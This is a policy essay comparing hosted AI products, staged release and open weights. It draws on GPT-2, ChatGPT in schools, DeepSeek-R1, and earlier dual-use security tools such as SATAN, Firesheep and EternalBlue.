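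Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. He accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and he said none of this rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He was more concerned about the future, because he thought the new account put the burden of proof on people who urged caution. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company would stop shipping.

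The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified its caution by citing spam, fake news and impersonation rather than a forecast about AGI, and from May onwards it followed a policy of learning from one version before publishing the next. OpenAI's later account fits February 2019 slightly better, when the company had announced only that it was withholding the full model and would discuss the strategy again in six months.

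OpenAI seems to have softened its wording. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a response by the blogger thezvi, quotes a version of the passage that called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, but defends the caution itself. Critics in 2019 wanted the full weights immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with them. The fear turned out to be unfounded, but OpenAI could only learn that by testing it, and thezvi thinks the test was worth doing while the company could still turn the model off. This is too generous to staged release, because OpenAI could have kept the full model private but could not have turned off the versions it had already published.

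Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy, works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages about three months apart, and each version was two or three times the size of the one before. The partners could compare them directly because they were all versions of the same model, but outsiders have much less to compare when a developer releases a new model with new abilities.

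### ChatGPT and the schools

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. By May 2023, 59 per cent of American adults had heard of it, but only 14 per cent had tried it, according to Pew Research Center figures in Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, with more than 100 million of them paying, according to company figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI also said that users were making 1.5 billion images a week and that 250 million of them were using voice features, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. No outside body has audited these figures, but even half as many users would probably exceed the number of people who have used generative AI directly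 through any downloadable model.

Schools and universities had to respond quickly because students could use ChatGPT to write their essays. New York City's public schools blocked it on their devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after the launch, and dropped the policy in May. Universities faced a harder problem, since they could not control what students did at home. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to their own university's take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers missed 94 per cent of the AI submissions and, on average, gave them better grades than the real students got.

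Some universities have since changed how they assess students. In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing assessments into supervised ones, where staff control whether students can use AI, and open ones, where students may use it. A supervised exam does not depend on anyone recognising machine-written text, so it should still work as models get better at writing. But it costs more to run and cannot test everything a long essay can.

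A British student survey suggests that universities wrote rules on AI faster than they taught students to use it. The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, questioned 1,041 undergraduates and found that 88 per cent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Four in five said that their university's policy on AI was clear, but only 36 per cent had received its help in developing AI skills. The answers don't show whether students followed the rules or learned less.

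All this followed the launch of a hosted product, but hosting alone does not explain it. GPT-2's full weights had been public for three years by then. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 through its API since June 2020, and by March 2022 anyone in a supported country could sign up. Neither led to a comparable change in schools. ChatGPT wrote far better than GPT-2, but its model was closely related to ones already in the API. It probably differed from those mainly in being free and easy enough for a 15-year-old to use without instructions. An easy product seems to matter more for mass exposure than whether the weights are public.

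### Six differences

The three options differ in ways that affect who can learn and what they can do about it.

| | Hosted product | Staged release of weights | Open weights at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people meet the technology? | Over a billion in ChatGPT's case | Few at first, then more as others build products | Unknown; mainly skilled users until someone builds a product |
| What can the developer observe? | Accounts, requests and outputs | Partners' findings and public behaviour | Public behaviour |
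| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | It can cancel the next stage but not recall earlier ones | No |
| Can defenders modify the model? | Only as far as the developer allows | Partners can first, then everyone | Yes |
| Can outsiders study it? | Mainly through its outputs | Partners can first, then everyone | Yes, including its internals |
| Who bears the cost of misuse? | The developer pays for some of the policing; victims and institutions bear the rest | Mostly victims and institutions | Almost entirely victims and institutions |

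The first row needs some care because nobody has to report running an open-weight model, so nobody knows how many people use them. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, which gives some idea of the activity around them. Downloads are not a reliable measure of use either, since one person may download a dozen models and never open most of them, and an app with a million users may run on a single download.

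### What hosting allows

The case for hosting is that a developer can learn from how people use a model and then correct problems. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews OpenAI's nearly two years of running GPT-3 through its API. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

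OpenAI initially limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it ran a trial of longer outputs, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. OpenAI could not have run this trial if the model's weights had been public.

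Much of this learning stayed inside OpenAI. In 2022 the company was still "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents. Monitoring helps society adapt only as far as the developer shares what it finds. If a developer detects a new kind of fraud and blocks the accounts, its own product becomes safer, but banks and police learn about the fraud only if the developer tells them. Monitoring also depends on a company's willingness to do it. The voice-cloning firms that asked users only to tick a box had the same technical means to monitor use as OpenAI.

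Italy provided an early test of whether a government could have a hosted product withdrawn. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over its collection of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. On 25 April OpenAI introduced a setting that let users decide which of their conversations it could use to train its models, and on 28 April the authority announced that OpenAI had met its demands and could resume the service. Four weeks of lost access had given the regulator leverage that it would not have had over a downloaded model such as GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX, which users in Italy could still run throughout the ban.

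thezvi separates closed from open iterative deployment because a developer can reverse a closed release, and argues that a developer can responsibly move much faster with the closed kind. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual release in general may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. A developer that hosts its model can stop such exposure, but only after noticing it, as the Grok affair showed.

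### What the weights allow

Hosted products do not reach everyone. OpenAI offers its API only in certain countries, and a hospital or a ministry may be unable to send confidential records to a foreign company. A downloaded model avoids both problems. If commercial services handle a country's main language badly, a bank there could adapt an open model to recognise scam messages in that language. *Beyond the Binary* reports that GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Most of those projects probably have nothing to do with defence, but they suggest that open tools reach developers in places where commercial products are less established.

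Open weights also let defenders work without asking permission. A security team that downloads an open model such as GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in 2026, can test attacks on its own network and keep the results private. A hosted provider may refuse the same requests because it can't tell the team from a criminal. But honest users who modify an open model can make it less safe by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which ordinary retraining weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to reveal the damage.

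Independent research may be the strongest argument for open weights. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internals, repeat an experiment on the same version years later, and publish results that embarrass the developer. With a hosted model, they depend on the company's terms of use, and the company can change or retire the model during a study. Some research needs neither the weights nor the company's help, such as the study by Scarfe and colleagues, which needed only GPT-4's answers.

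The four GPT-2 partnerships show that a developer can give some researchers a model's weights without publishing them. The partners could retrain the full model months before anyone else outside OpenAI had it. But OpenAI chose the partners and bound them by a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use. A wider scheme could admit far more defenders, but someone would have to check who they were, and each extra copy would make a leak more likely. It would also do little for small organisations that no developer has heard of.

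### Who pays for misuse

A company that hosts a model pays the staff who look for misuse, and regulators can fine it if it breaks the law, so it has some reason to prevent harm. A developer that publishes weights can avoid much of this expense. Its licence may forbid certain uses, but such terms are hard to enforce. According to *Beyond the Binary*, people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited military use.

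A developer that hosts its model still leaves other people to deal with some of the effects. OpenAI did not pay universities to redesign their exams. In 2022 it said that fully automated copywriting could benefit its customers while worsening the information that everyone else relies on. ChatGPT's effect on education came from ordinary use as much as from misuse, and most of the people who had to adapt had not chosen to adopt the product. Publishing the weights would not have reduced the work they had to do.

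### Which adaptation each can claim

Hosted products seem to have done the most to familiarise the public with AI and to prompt institutions to write rules. ChatGPT reached far more people than any open model is known to have reached, and schools responded within weeks. Hosting also lets developers build safeguards after watching their users, though those protect people only from that developer's product. Open weights seem to have contributed more to technical defence, including the detectors that researchers built from open generators, and to research that a developer might not welcome. They may also be the only practical way to prepare in places that hosted products don't serve. Staged release can give a head start to the people who get access first, and GPT-2's partners used theirs.

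These claims are difficult to test because hosted and open models are in use at the same time. Suppose a bank learns from news about ElevenLabs, a hosted product, that criminals can copy a customer's voice. Its engineers then use the open tool GPT-SoVITS to make thousands of fake clips to train a detector, which they use against voice clones of every kind. If either tool had been missing, the bank might have found a substitute, or might have done nothing for another two years.

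The categories also overlap. In 2019 the developer Adam King used the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI had published to build Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the model. Its visitors used a hosted product that existed only because of an open release. A survey would probably have counted them with the users of commercial chatbots. Harm is just as hard to assign to a category, because people can rarely tell from a fake picture alone which model made it.

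Timing also makes the comparison difficult. Open models have usually followed hosted ones of similar ability, so many people know roughly what a new open model can do before they can download it. If they cope well, the earlier hosted product may be the reason. If the open model had come first, they might have coped badly, or they might have learned just as much from it.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was close to a natural experiment. For four weeks, ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Italy but available in neighbouring countries, and open models remained available in all of them. Researchers could compare how people in these countries used AI during the ban, but not how institutions adapted, because a school system or a bank takes far longer than four weeks to change.

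## Earlier dual-use information technologies and how society adapted

The effects of open AI models are hard to separate from those of hosted ones, but older dual-use tools, which help both attackers and defenders, have a longer record. EleutherAI appealed to that record when it called language models a "Photoshop for text", and computer security researchers have long published flaws so that someone will fix them. How far these precedents support open release depends on who could fix the weaknesses the tools exposed, how long they took, and whether the tools prompted them to do it.

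### SATAN

In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It checked other computers over the internet for about a dozen known weaknesses, such as a file-sharing system that let strangers in, and listed the ones it found with pointers to the repairs. The list was as useful to an intruder as to the computer's owner, although SATAN itself did not break into anything.

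Newspapers expected trouble, and the Oakland Tribune compared SATAN's release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Protecting Networks with SATAN*, 1998). Farmer had recently become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. According to *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), the company told him he could give SATAN only to its customers, develop it as a product with the company, or not release it, and he left instead.

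The two programmers planned a staged release 24 years before GPT-2's. According to a mailing-list post called *Satan-where to find it*, selected experts would get a copy on 24 February and selected major sites would get one on 15 March, when the public could read the documentation. Everyone else would get the program on 5 April.

Defenders used those weeks to prepare. The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of computer break-ins, examined a test version and published a list of the weaknesses the tool checked for, with advice on fixing them. None of the weaknesses was new, and some of the fixes dated from 1991. IBM wrote similar guidance for its customers, and CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer security team, circulated it. CERT still thought that such an easy-to-use tool would increase the threat to sites that had not made the fixes.

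The yearly totals of reported incidents do not show the predicted wave of break-ins. *CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics* lists 2,341 incidents in 1994, up 75 per cent from the previous year, and 2,412 in 1995, up 3 per cent. But the CERT team attributed the slowdown partly to other response teams taking reports and to sites handling repeat incidents themselves. The count is also a poor measure of harm, because one incident could involve a single site or thousands.

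Intruders kept attacking the weaknesses that SATAN looked for. In July 1995, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) reported that attacks on NFS, the file-sharing system, had increased greatly, that many succeeded, and that programs to automate them were widespread. It did not mention SATAN. In November, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995) described several reports a week of intruders scanning networks with ISS, a free tool from about two years earlier. SATAN may therefore have added little to what intruders could already do, which makes it a weak test of what happens when a release adds a lot.

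It is also doubtful that the owners of vulnerable computers fixed much. In late 1996, 20 months after SATAN's release, Farmer used it and a few extra tests to scan about 2,200 computers without breaking into them (*Shall We Dust Moscow?*, 1996).

| Computers scanned | Number | Potentially vulnerable | Of which almost wide open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank websites | 660 | 68% | 36% |
| US federal websites | 47 | 62% | 38% |
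| All high-profile websites | 1,734 | 65% | 31% |
| Computers chosen at random | 469 | 33% | 17% |

The last column gives a share of all the computers scanned. The figures show that many known holes were still open after the release of SATAN, a free and famous scanner. They do not establish whether security had improved, because Farmer had no matching scan from before SATAN and described the percentages as upper limits.

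Farmer gives some reasons in the last part of his paper, *Conclusions and Recommendations*. Organisations new to the internet expected equipment that worked like a cash register, and few had anyone who could secure it. Specialists discussed break-ins constantly, but the information seldom reached anyone else. Farmer thought the only lasting solution was for manufacturers to sell safer systems, which an administrator with a scanner could not make happen.

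The damage was mostly embarrassing. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, recalls that intruders put swastikas on the Justice Department's website and renamed the CIA the "Central Stupidity Agency". He does not connect either attack to SATAN. In 1996, banks typically kept customers' accounts on separate machines from their websites, so someone who broke into a bank's website could not take money.

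### The DES cracker

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, scrambled data with a secret key of 56 binary digits. Banks used it to protect the PINs of payment cards. Someone without the key could try all 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. Cryptographers had complained since the 1970s that there were too few possible keys. US officials replied that reading a single message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months.

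The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, built a machine to prove them wrong. In July 1998 EFF announced that the machine had cost less than $250,000, had taken under a year to build, and had found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. It tested 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes

2⁵⁶ ÷ 88 billion ≈ 819,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 days

and on average the right key turns up halfway through. The message read, "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys." Each extra digit doubles the number of keys, so a 128-digit key would have been far beyond any such machine. In January 1999, with help from nearly 100,000 PCs, the same machine solved another contest in just over 22 hours, according to EFF (1999).

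The US standards agency, NIST, was already working on a stronger standard when the cracker won its contest. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement* dates serious planning to 1996 and the first public call for comments to January 1997, 18 months before the win. Smid, who led the work, adds in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that NIST had said in 1993 that it would consider alternatives at its 1998 review. The new standard, AES, came out in November 2001.

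The cracker did change what NIST told people to do in the meantime. Six months after the contest, the agency wrote in the Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal, that "following a recent hardware based DES key exhaustion attack" it could no longer support DES for many uses. It told government agencies to move to Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. It is unusual for the responsible institution to name a public demonstration as its reason for acting.

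Replacing the equipment took most of a decade. Government agencies could keep using DES in old systems until May 2005. MasterCard required new cash machines to be capable of Triple DES from April 2002 and wanted all machines converted by April 2005, but then granted many extensions. Some time before Visa's deadline at the end of 2007, American Banker's *Big ISOs Trailing Banks in Triple DES Compliance* reported that the largest banks had converted 81 per cent of their machines and large independent operators, whose machines were usually in shops, had converted 52 per cent. In July 2008, ten years after the cracker, some operators had still not finished (Wollenhaupt, 2008).

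No large theft through a cracked DES key became publicly known in those years, although a spy agency that read messages this way would be unlikely to have announced it. The slow repair was probably tolerable because the attack was also slow. A criminal needed an expensive machine and several days to crack each key, and cracking one key didn't help with the next.

EFF also published the machine's complete design, in a printed book because export rules might have made it a crime to post it online. That let other researchers check the work. But NIST cited the attack, and it would presumably have reacted the same way if EFF had won the contest and kept the design secret, so a convincing demonstration may be enough to persuade a skeptical official.

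### Firesheep and encrypted web pages

After a user logs in, a website usually gives her browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. In 2010, many large sites encrypted the log-in page but not the pages after it. On an open Wi-Fi network, such as one in a café, anyone nearby could copy the cookie and use it to access her account.

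Specialists knew about this. In 2007 the researcher Robert Graham demonstrated the attack and published tools for it, but they took some skill to use, and most large sites changed nothing. In October 2010 Eric Butler, a programmer, released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. It listed the names and pictures of people on the same network, and a double click opened their accounts. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times within about a day.

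Users could protect themselves only by avoiding open networks or installing other software. Websites had to fix the underlying problem by encrypting every page. Facebook offered this as an option in January 2011, three months after Firesheep, and made it the default for everyone in July 2013. Twitter offered the option in March 2011 and switched it on for all users in February 2012. Nobody counted the accounts hijacked in the meantime.

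The timing suggests that Firesheep mattered, but other events did too. Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, after hackers in China attacked the company. Around New Year 2011, somebody was stealing Facebook passwords across Tunisia during the uprising there, and Facebook turned on encryption for Tunisia before offering the option to the rest of the world. Firesheep probably led Facebook and Twitter to offer encryption sooner, but nobody knows by how many months.

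Firesheep's influence on the rest of the web is harder to find. According to Firefox's measurements, about 39 per cent of page loads used encryption in late 2015, five years after Firesheep's release. The share passed half around the beginning of 2017 and reached about 81 per cent in early 2020. Shortly before or during that rise, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance (2013), Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results (2014), and a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving away the necessary certificates (December 2015). From 2018, Google's Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". Small sites adopted encryption once it was free and mostly automatic, and once browsers marked sites without it as insecure.

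Graham's 2007 tools and Firesheep, released in 2010, exploited the same flaw, and both were public. But Firesheep introduced the attack to people who had never heard of cookies. As with ChatGPT, ease of use seems to have mattered more than publication itself.

### Photoshop

Adobe began selling Photoshop in 1990. The program ran on the customer's own computer, so Adobe could not watch what people did with it. Adobe later added a feature that stopped users from editing pictures of banknotes, but older copies kept working without it. In these respects, Photoshop was more like an open AI model than a hosted one.

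The weakness was that readers trusted photographs as records of real events. Skilled retouchers had exploited this trust for over a century, and *National Geographic* had used earlier digital equipment to move two pyramids closer together for its February 1982 cover. No company could fix this weakness by sending readers an update, and institutions that published pictures could only protect their own pages.

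News organisations wrote rules fairly early. In 1991, the US National Press Photographers Association declared that altering a photograph's content to deceive the public was wrong. Enforcement often depended on outsiders. In August 2006, bloggers noticed repeated patterns in the smoke in a picture of Beirut. Reuters had distributed the picture without noticing them. The agency then stopped working with the photographer, withdrew all 920 of his pictures from sale, and tightened its editing rules.

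Image forensics came after Photoshop. Researchers published methods for finding copied patches within a picture around 2003, and for matching a picture to the tiny flaws in a particular camera's sensor around 2006. Digital cameras and the internet contributed as much to the demand for these methods as Photoshop did, so it is hard to treat the methods as a response to one program.

The best data on how institutions adapted to Photoshop come from scientific publishing. In 2002 the *Journal of Cell Biology* began checking the images in every paper it had accepted. About a quarter of the papers had at least one figure that broke its rules, and in about 1 per cent the editors found manipulation serious enough to withdraw the acceptance. In 2016 the microbiologists Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang published a survey of 20,621 papers from 40 journals. They found suspiciously duplicated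 images in 3.8 per cent of the papers overall but in only 0.3 per cent of those from the *Journal of Cell Biology*. The journals differed in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. Although the checks appeared to work, most journals had still not adopted them 26 years after Photoshop's release.

EleutherAI was right that society got by without banning Photoshop. Society relied on editors and checks, mostly inside institutions that had a reputation to lose, while ordinary readers became little better at spotting altered images.

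### Two attacks for which a patch existed

The strongest case against the analogy began with EternalBlue, a program that the US National Security Agency wrote to take control of Windows computers through a flaw in how they shared files. The agency never meant to publish it. Microsoft released a free patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the stolen program on the internet. Anyone responsible for a Windows network therefore had a month to install the patch before the leak, and the leak itself was a very public warning.

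On 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak, someone released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health service's computer agency had told trusts in March and April to install the patch.

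NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread partly through EternalBlue, but it also collected administrators' passwords and used them to reach computers that had the patch, so one unpatched machine could put the rest of a company's network at risk. The shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

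EternalBlue was leaked rather than deliberately released, and it was a working exploit, whereas SATAN only produced reports. But the repair was easier than in any of the other cases, because the flaw was known and the fix was free and usually took only minutes and a restart to install. Many organisations put it off because they feared breaking old software or didn't know which machines they had.

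The leak clearly contributed to the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, because both attacks reused the leaked program. The benefits of SATAN and Firesheep are much harder to trace to the tools.

### When public exposure worked

These cases are not a representative sample of dual-use technology, but they suggest four conditions under which publishing a dangerous tool leads to repairs without causing too much harm.

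| | Identifiable flaw | Owner able to fix it | Repair ahead of exploitation | Recoverable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | Yes | In principle, though many lacked the skill | Not at many sites | Mostly |
| DES cracker | Yes, the short key | Yes, at some expense | Apparently | Not for secrets already read |
| Firesheep | Yes | Yes, the websites | No | Mostly |
| Photoshop | No, only readers' trust | Only within each publication | No | Sometimes |
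| EternalBlue | Yes | Yes, with a free patch | Not for the victims | Often not |

The third condition, the speed of repair relative to the speed of attack, is the main difference between the DES cracker and EternalBlue. Banks took about ten years to convert their cash machines, apparently without serious harm, while hospitals were hit even though a patch had been available for two months. A program that copies itself can attack very fast. The fourth condition determines how much it matters if repair comes too late.

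Open AI models meet the first condition only for some uses. If a model finds a bug in a program or copies a voice well enough to pass a bank's identity check, there is a specific fault to fix. A fake nude of a classmate involves no such fault, and neither does a persuasive lie, which is closer to the Photoshop case.

The second condition tends to fail in the same cases. A software maker can fix the bug and a bank can stop accepting voiceprints, but no one is responsible for maintaining the public's trust in photographs. An open model is also harder to repair than Windows was, because people who want its dangerous ability will keep the old version, whereas most of Microsoft's customers wanted the patch.

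Institutions have mostly been too slow to meet the third condition for image and voice generators, because misuse began long before most of the new rules took effect. Repair has the best chance of keeping up when the problem is a software flaw, and the AI models of 2026 have put patching to a much harder test than SATAN did.

Whether the harm can be undone depends on the use. A bank can refund a customer and an agency can restore a defaced website, but nobody can delete a sexual image from every phone that holds a copy, and some possible uses of stronger models would kill people. It was reasonable to tolerate a few years of mistakes with SATAN while everyone learned, partly because an intruder who broke into a bank's website could not reach the money.

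A general-purpose model also has a wider range of uses than any of these tools. SATAN checked for about a dozen faults, so six weeks of staged release gave the CERT team enough time to publish a nearly complete list of remedies before the public had the program. Nobody can write such a list for a model that users will retrain and apply to problems its developer never considered.

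## Hidden capability and sudden discovery

Specialists knew about the flaws behind SATAN and Firesheep for years before newspapers reported them. Similarly, an AI capability can exist, or be something somebody could quickly draw out of an existing system, while the public and institutions do not know about it or do not act on it. Researchers call this a capability overhang. Supporters of step-by-step release want to keep it small.

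### Three kinds of overhang

A company may keep its strongest model to itself. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, and during that time only OpenAI's staff and a few outside testers knew what the model could do.

A model that is already public may also have abilities that nobody has found. In 2022 researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google put the words "Let's think step by step" before a GPT-3 model's answers to arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 18 to 79 per cent without any retraining.

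Institutions may also ignore an ability that is public knowledge. Some banks still accepted voiceprints more than two years after Joseph Cox fooled one with a cloned voice.

Open weights help most when people are trying to find abilities that nobody knew a model had, because thousands of people can try new prompts, retrain the model and connect it to other software. They cannot reveal a stronger model that another company keeps private, and they don't ensure that institutions such as banks keep up with what people discover.

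### What sudden discovery can do

Suppose capability grows at a steady rate r, and people learn about each advance only after a delay T. When they catch up, they face a jump of

surprise = r × T

By the formula, if progress becomes twice as fast, a company that keeps its models private for as long as before hides twice as much capability. The formula is crude because it treats capability as a single number.

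Investors who all learn of a large advance on the same morning sell at the same time. Legislators may feel they must act before anyone knows what the new system does, and people who have never used anything like it have little basis for judging how frightened to be. States may react worst. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compared a rival's superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a neighbour's nuclear weapons. He thought the superintelligence could be more alarming, because there are strong norms against using nuclear weapons and none against using superintelligence. A government that discovered such a lead late might assume the worst and race to catch up.

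Gradual exposure is meant to shorten T. Several small surprises should be easier to adapt to than one large one, because people can correct their mistakes after each one. This works only if developers release models close to the best they have, and if people notice.

### Continuous progress and slow progress

OpenAI bases iterative deployment on its belief that progress towards AGI is continuous, so people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

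MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* disputes the meaning of "continuous". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. The response gives its author's own views.) Forecasters usually call progress continuous when new results fall on the line predicted by past results, and that line can be very steep. OpenAI expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. The MIRI author replied that being able to predict such an upheaval doesn't make it any safer.

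The objection is sound, because adaptation depends on how much changes in the time an institution needs to respond. Something that doubles every six months grows smoothly, but it would have grown about 180-fold in the 45 months between Stable Diffusion's release and the date the American duty to remove nonconsensual intimate images took effect.

OpenAI's position is still more defensible than the MIRI author allows. A developer can learn something from each system even if the systems come quickly, because it can test a new safeguard in days. Courts and school systems cannot work at that speed, so fast continuous progress might prepare developers reasonably well but leave everyone else badly prepared. The author also reads OpenAI as implying that building frontier systems is the only way to get meaningful evidence about safety. OpenAI made the weaker claim that it learned from deployment "rather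 than just theoretical principles". It also acknowledged that lessons from earlier models or training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of them, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who had extrapolated the older trend would have expected too little progress, even though developers were releasing models throughout.

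### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, which anyone could use and modify, even commercially. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. The company had hidden very little, but American investors reacted a week later as though they had discovered a secret.

| Date | What became public |
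|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI previewed o1, so people knew that reasoning models worked |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek let people try a preview of R1 on its website |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek published the weights of V3, the model underlying R1, and its training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app led the US App Store's chart of free apps, and technology shares fell |

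The low reported cost alarmed investors most. DeepSeek had reported that V3's final training run used 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which came to about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, and DeepSeek said in its report that it excluded research. Many people still took it as the full cost of matching OpenAI, which would have meant that American companies were buying far more chips than they needed.

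On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell about 3 per cent. Nvidia's shares regained about 9 per cent the next day, and by that summer the company was worth more than before the fall. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the time that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. As a competitor, he had an interest in playing down the news, but Nvidia's recovery suggests that investors had overreacted.

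This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that open release prevents sudden discovery. By the time of the crash, the cost figure had been public for a month and R1's weights for a week, including four trading days. Publication gave specialists the information, but most investors seem to have noticed only when DeepSeek's app, a hosted product, became popular and newspapers wrote about it.

Openness did help people check DeepSeek's claims once they were paying attention. Researchers could run R1 themselves instead of relying on its reported test scores. A group at Berkeley used a similar method to train a much smaller model on a simple number game, and reported spending about $30.

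The policy response was mostly about China and privacy. President Trump called the app's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days, Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems, and South Korea stopped new downloads for about ten weeks. These measures restricted a service that sent users' data to China, but not the model's weights, which American companies soon offered from their own servers. Nine days after the release, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, the ban could have covered anyone who downloaded the model. In April, a US House committee called for tighter controls on chip exports.

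Little of this helped anyone cope with what a reasoning model could do. The shock may also have sped up competition, since OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by promising to "pull up some releases".

### What open models reveal about closed ones

OpenAI hid o1's detailed reasoning from users and published little about its training. DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning in full, and DeepSeek's paper described how the company had automatically rewarded the model for correct answers during training. Outsiders could now study a model much like o1, although they could not confirm that OpenAI had used the same method.

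An open model also shows the minimum that the leading companies can build. If anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw, those companies can almost certainly build one that does too. But an open model doesn't show how much more they can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model, and concludes that closed models will give warning of dangerous open ones. On that view, open release is a poor way to find out what the frontier can do, since people mostly learn about future open models from closed ones.

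Hosted products may not show what the most capable models can do either. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them, partly so that competitors could not copy the originals. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also named pressures to release, such as the need to make money and a culture of boasting.

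*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models that a company uses internally for privileged work. The second kind may also be on sale to the public, so a customer might know such a model well without knowing how much freedom it has inside the company or what thousands of copies can do together.

### The gap inside Anthropic

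The best evidence on internal models comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it free access to their models. It studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

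METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought most of the current acceleration probably came from using AI to do AI research.

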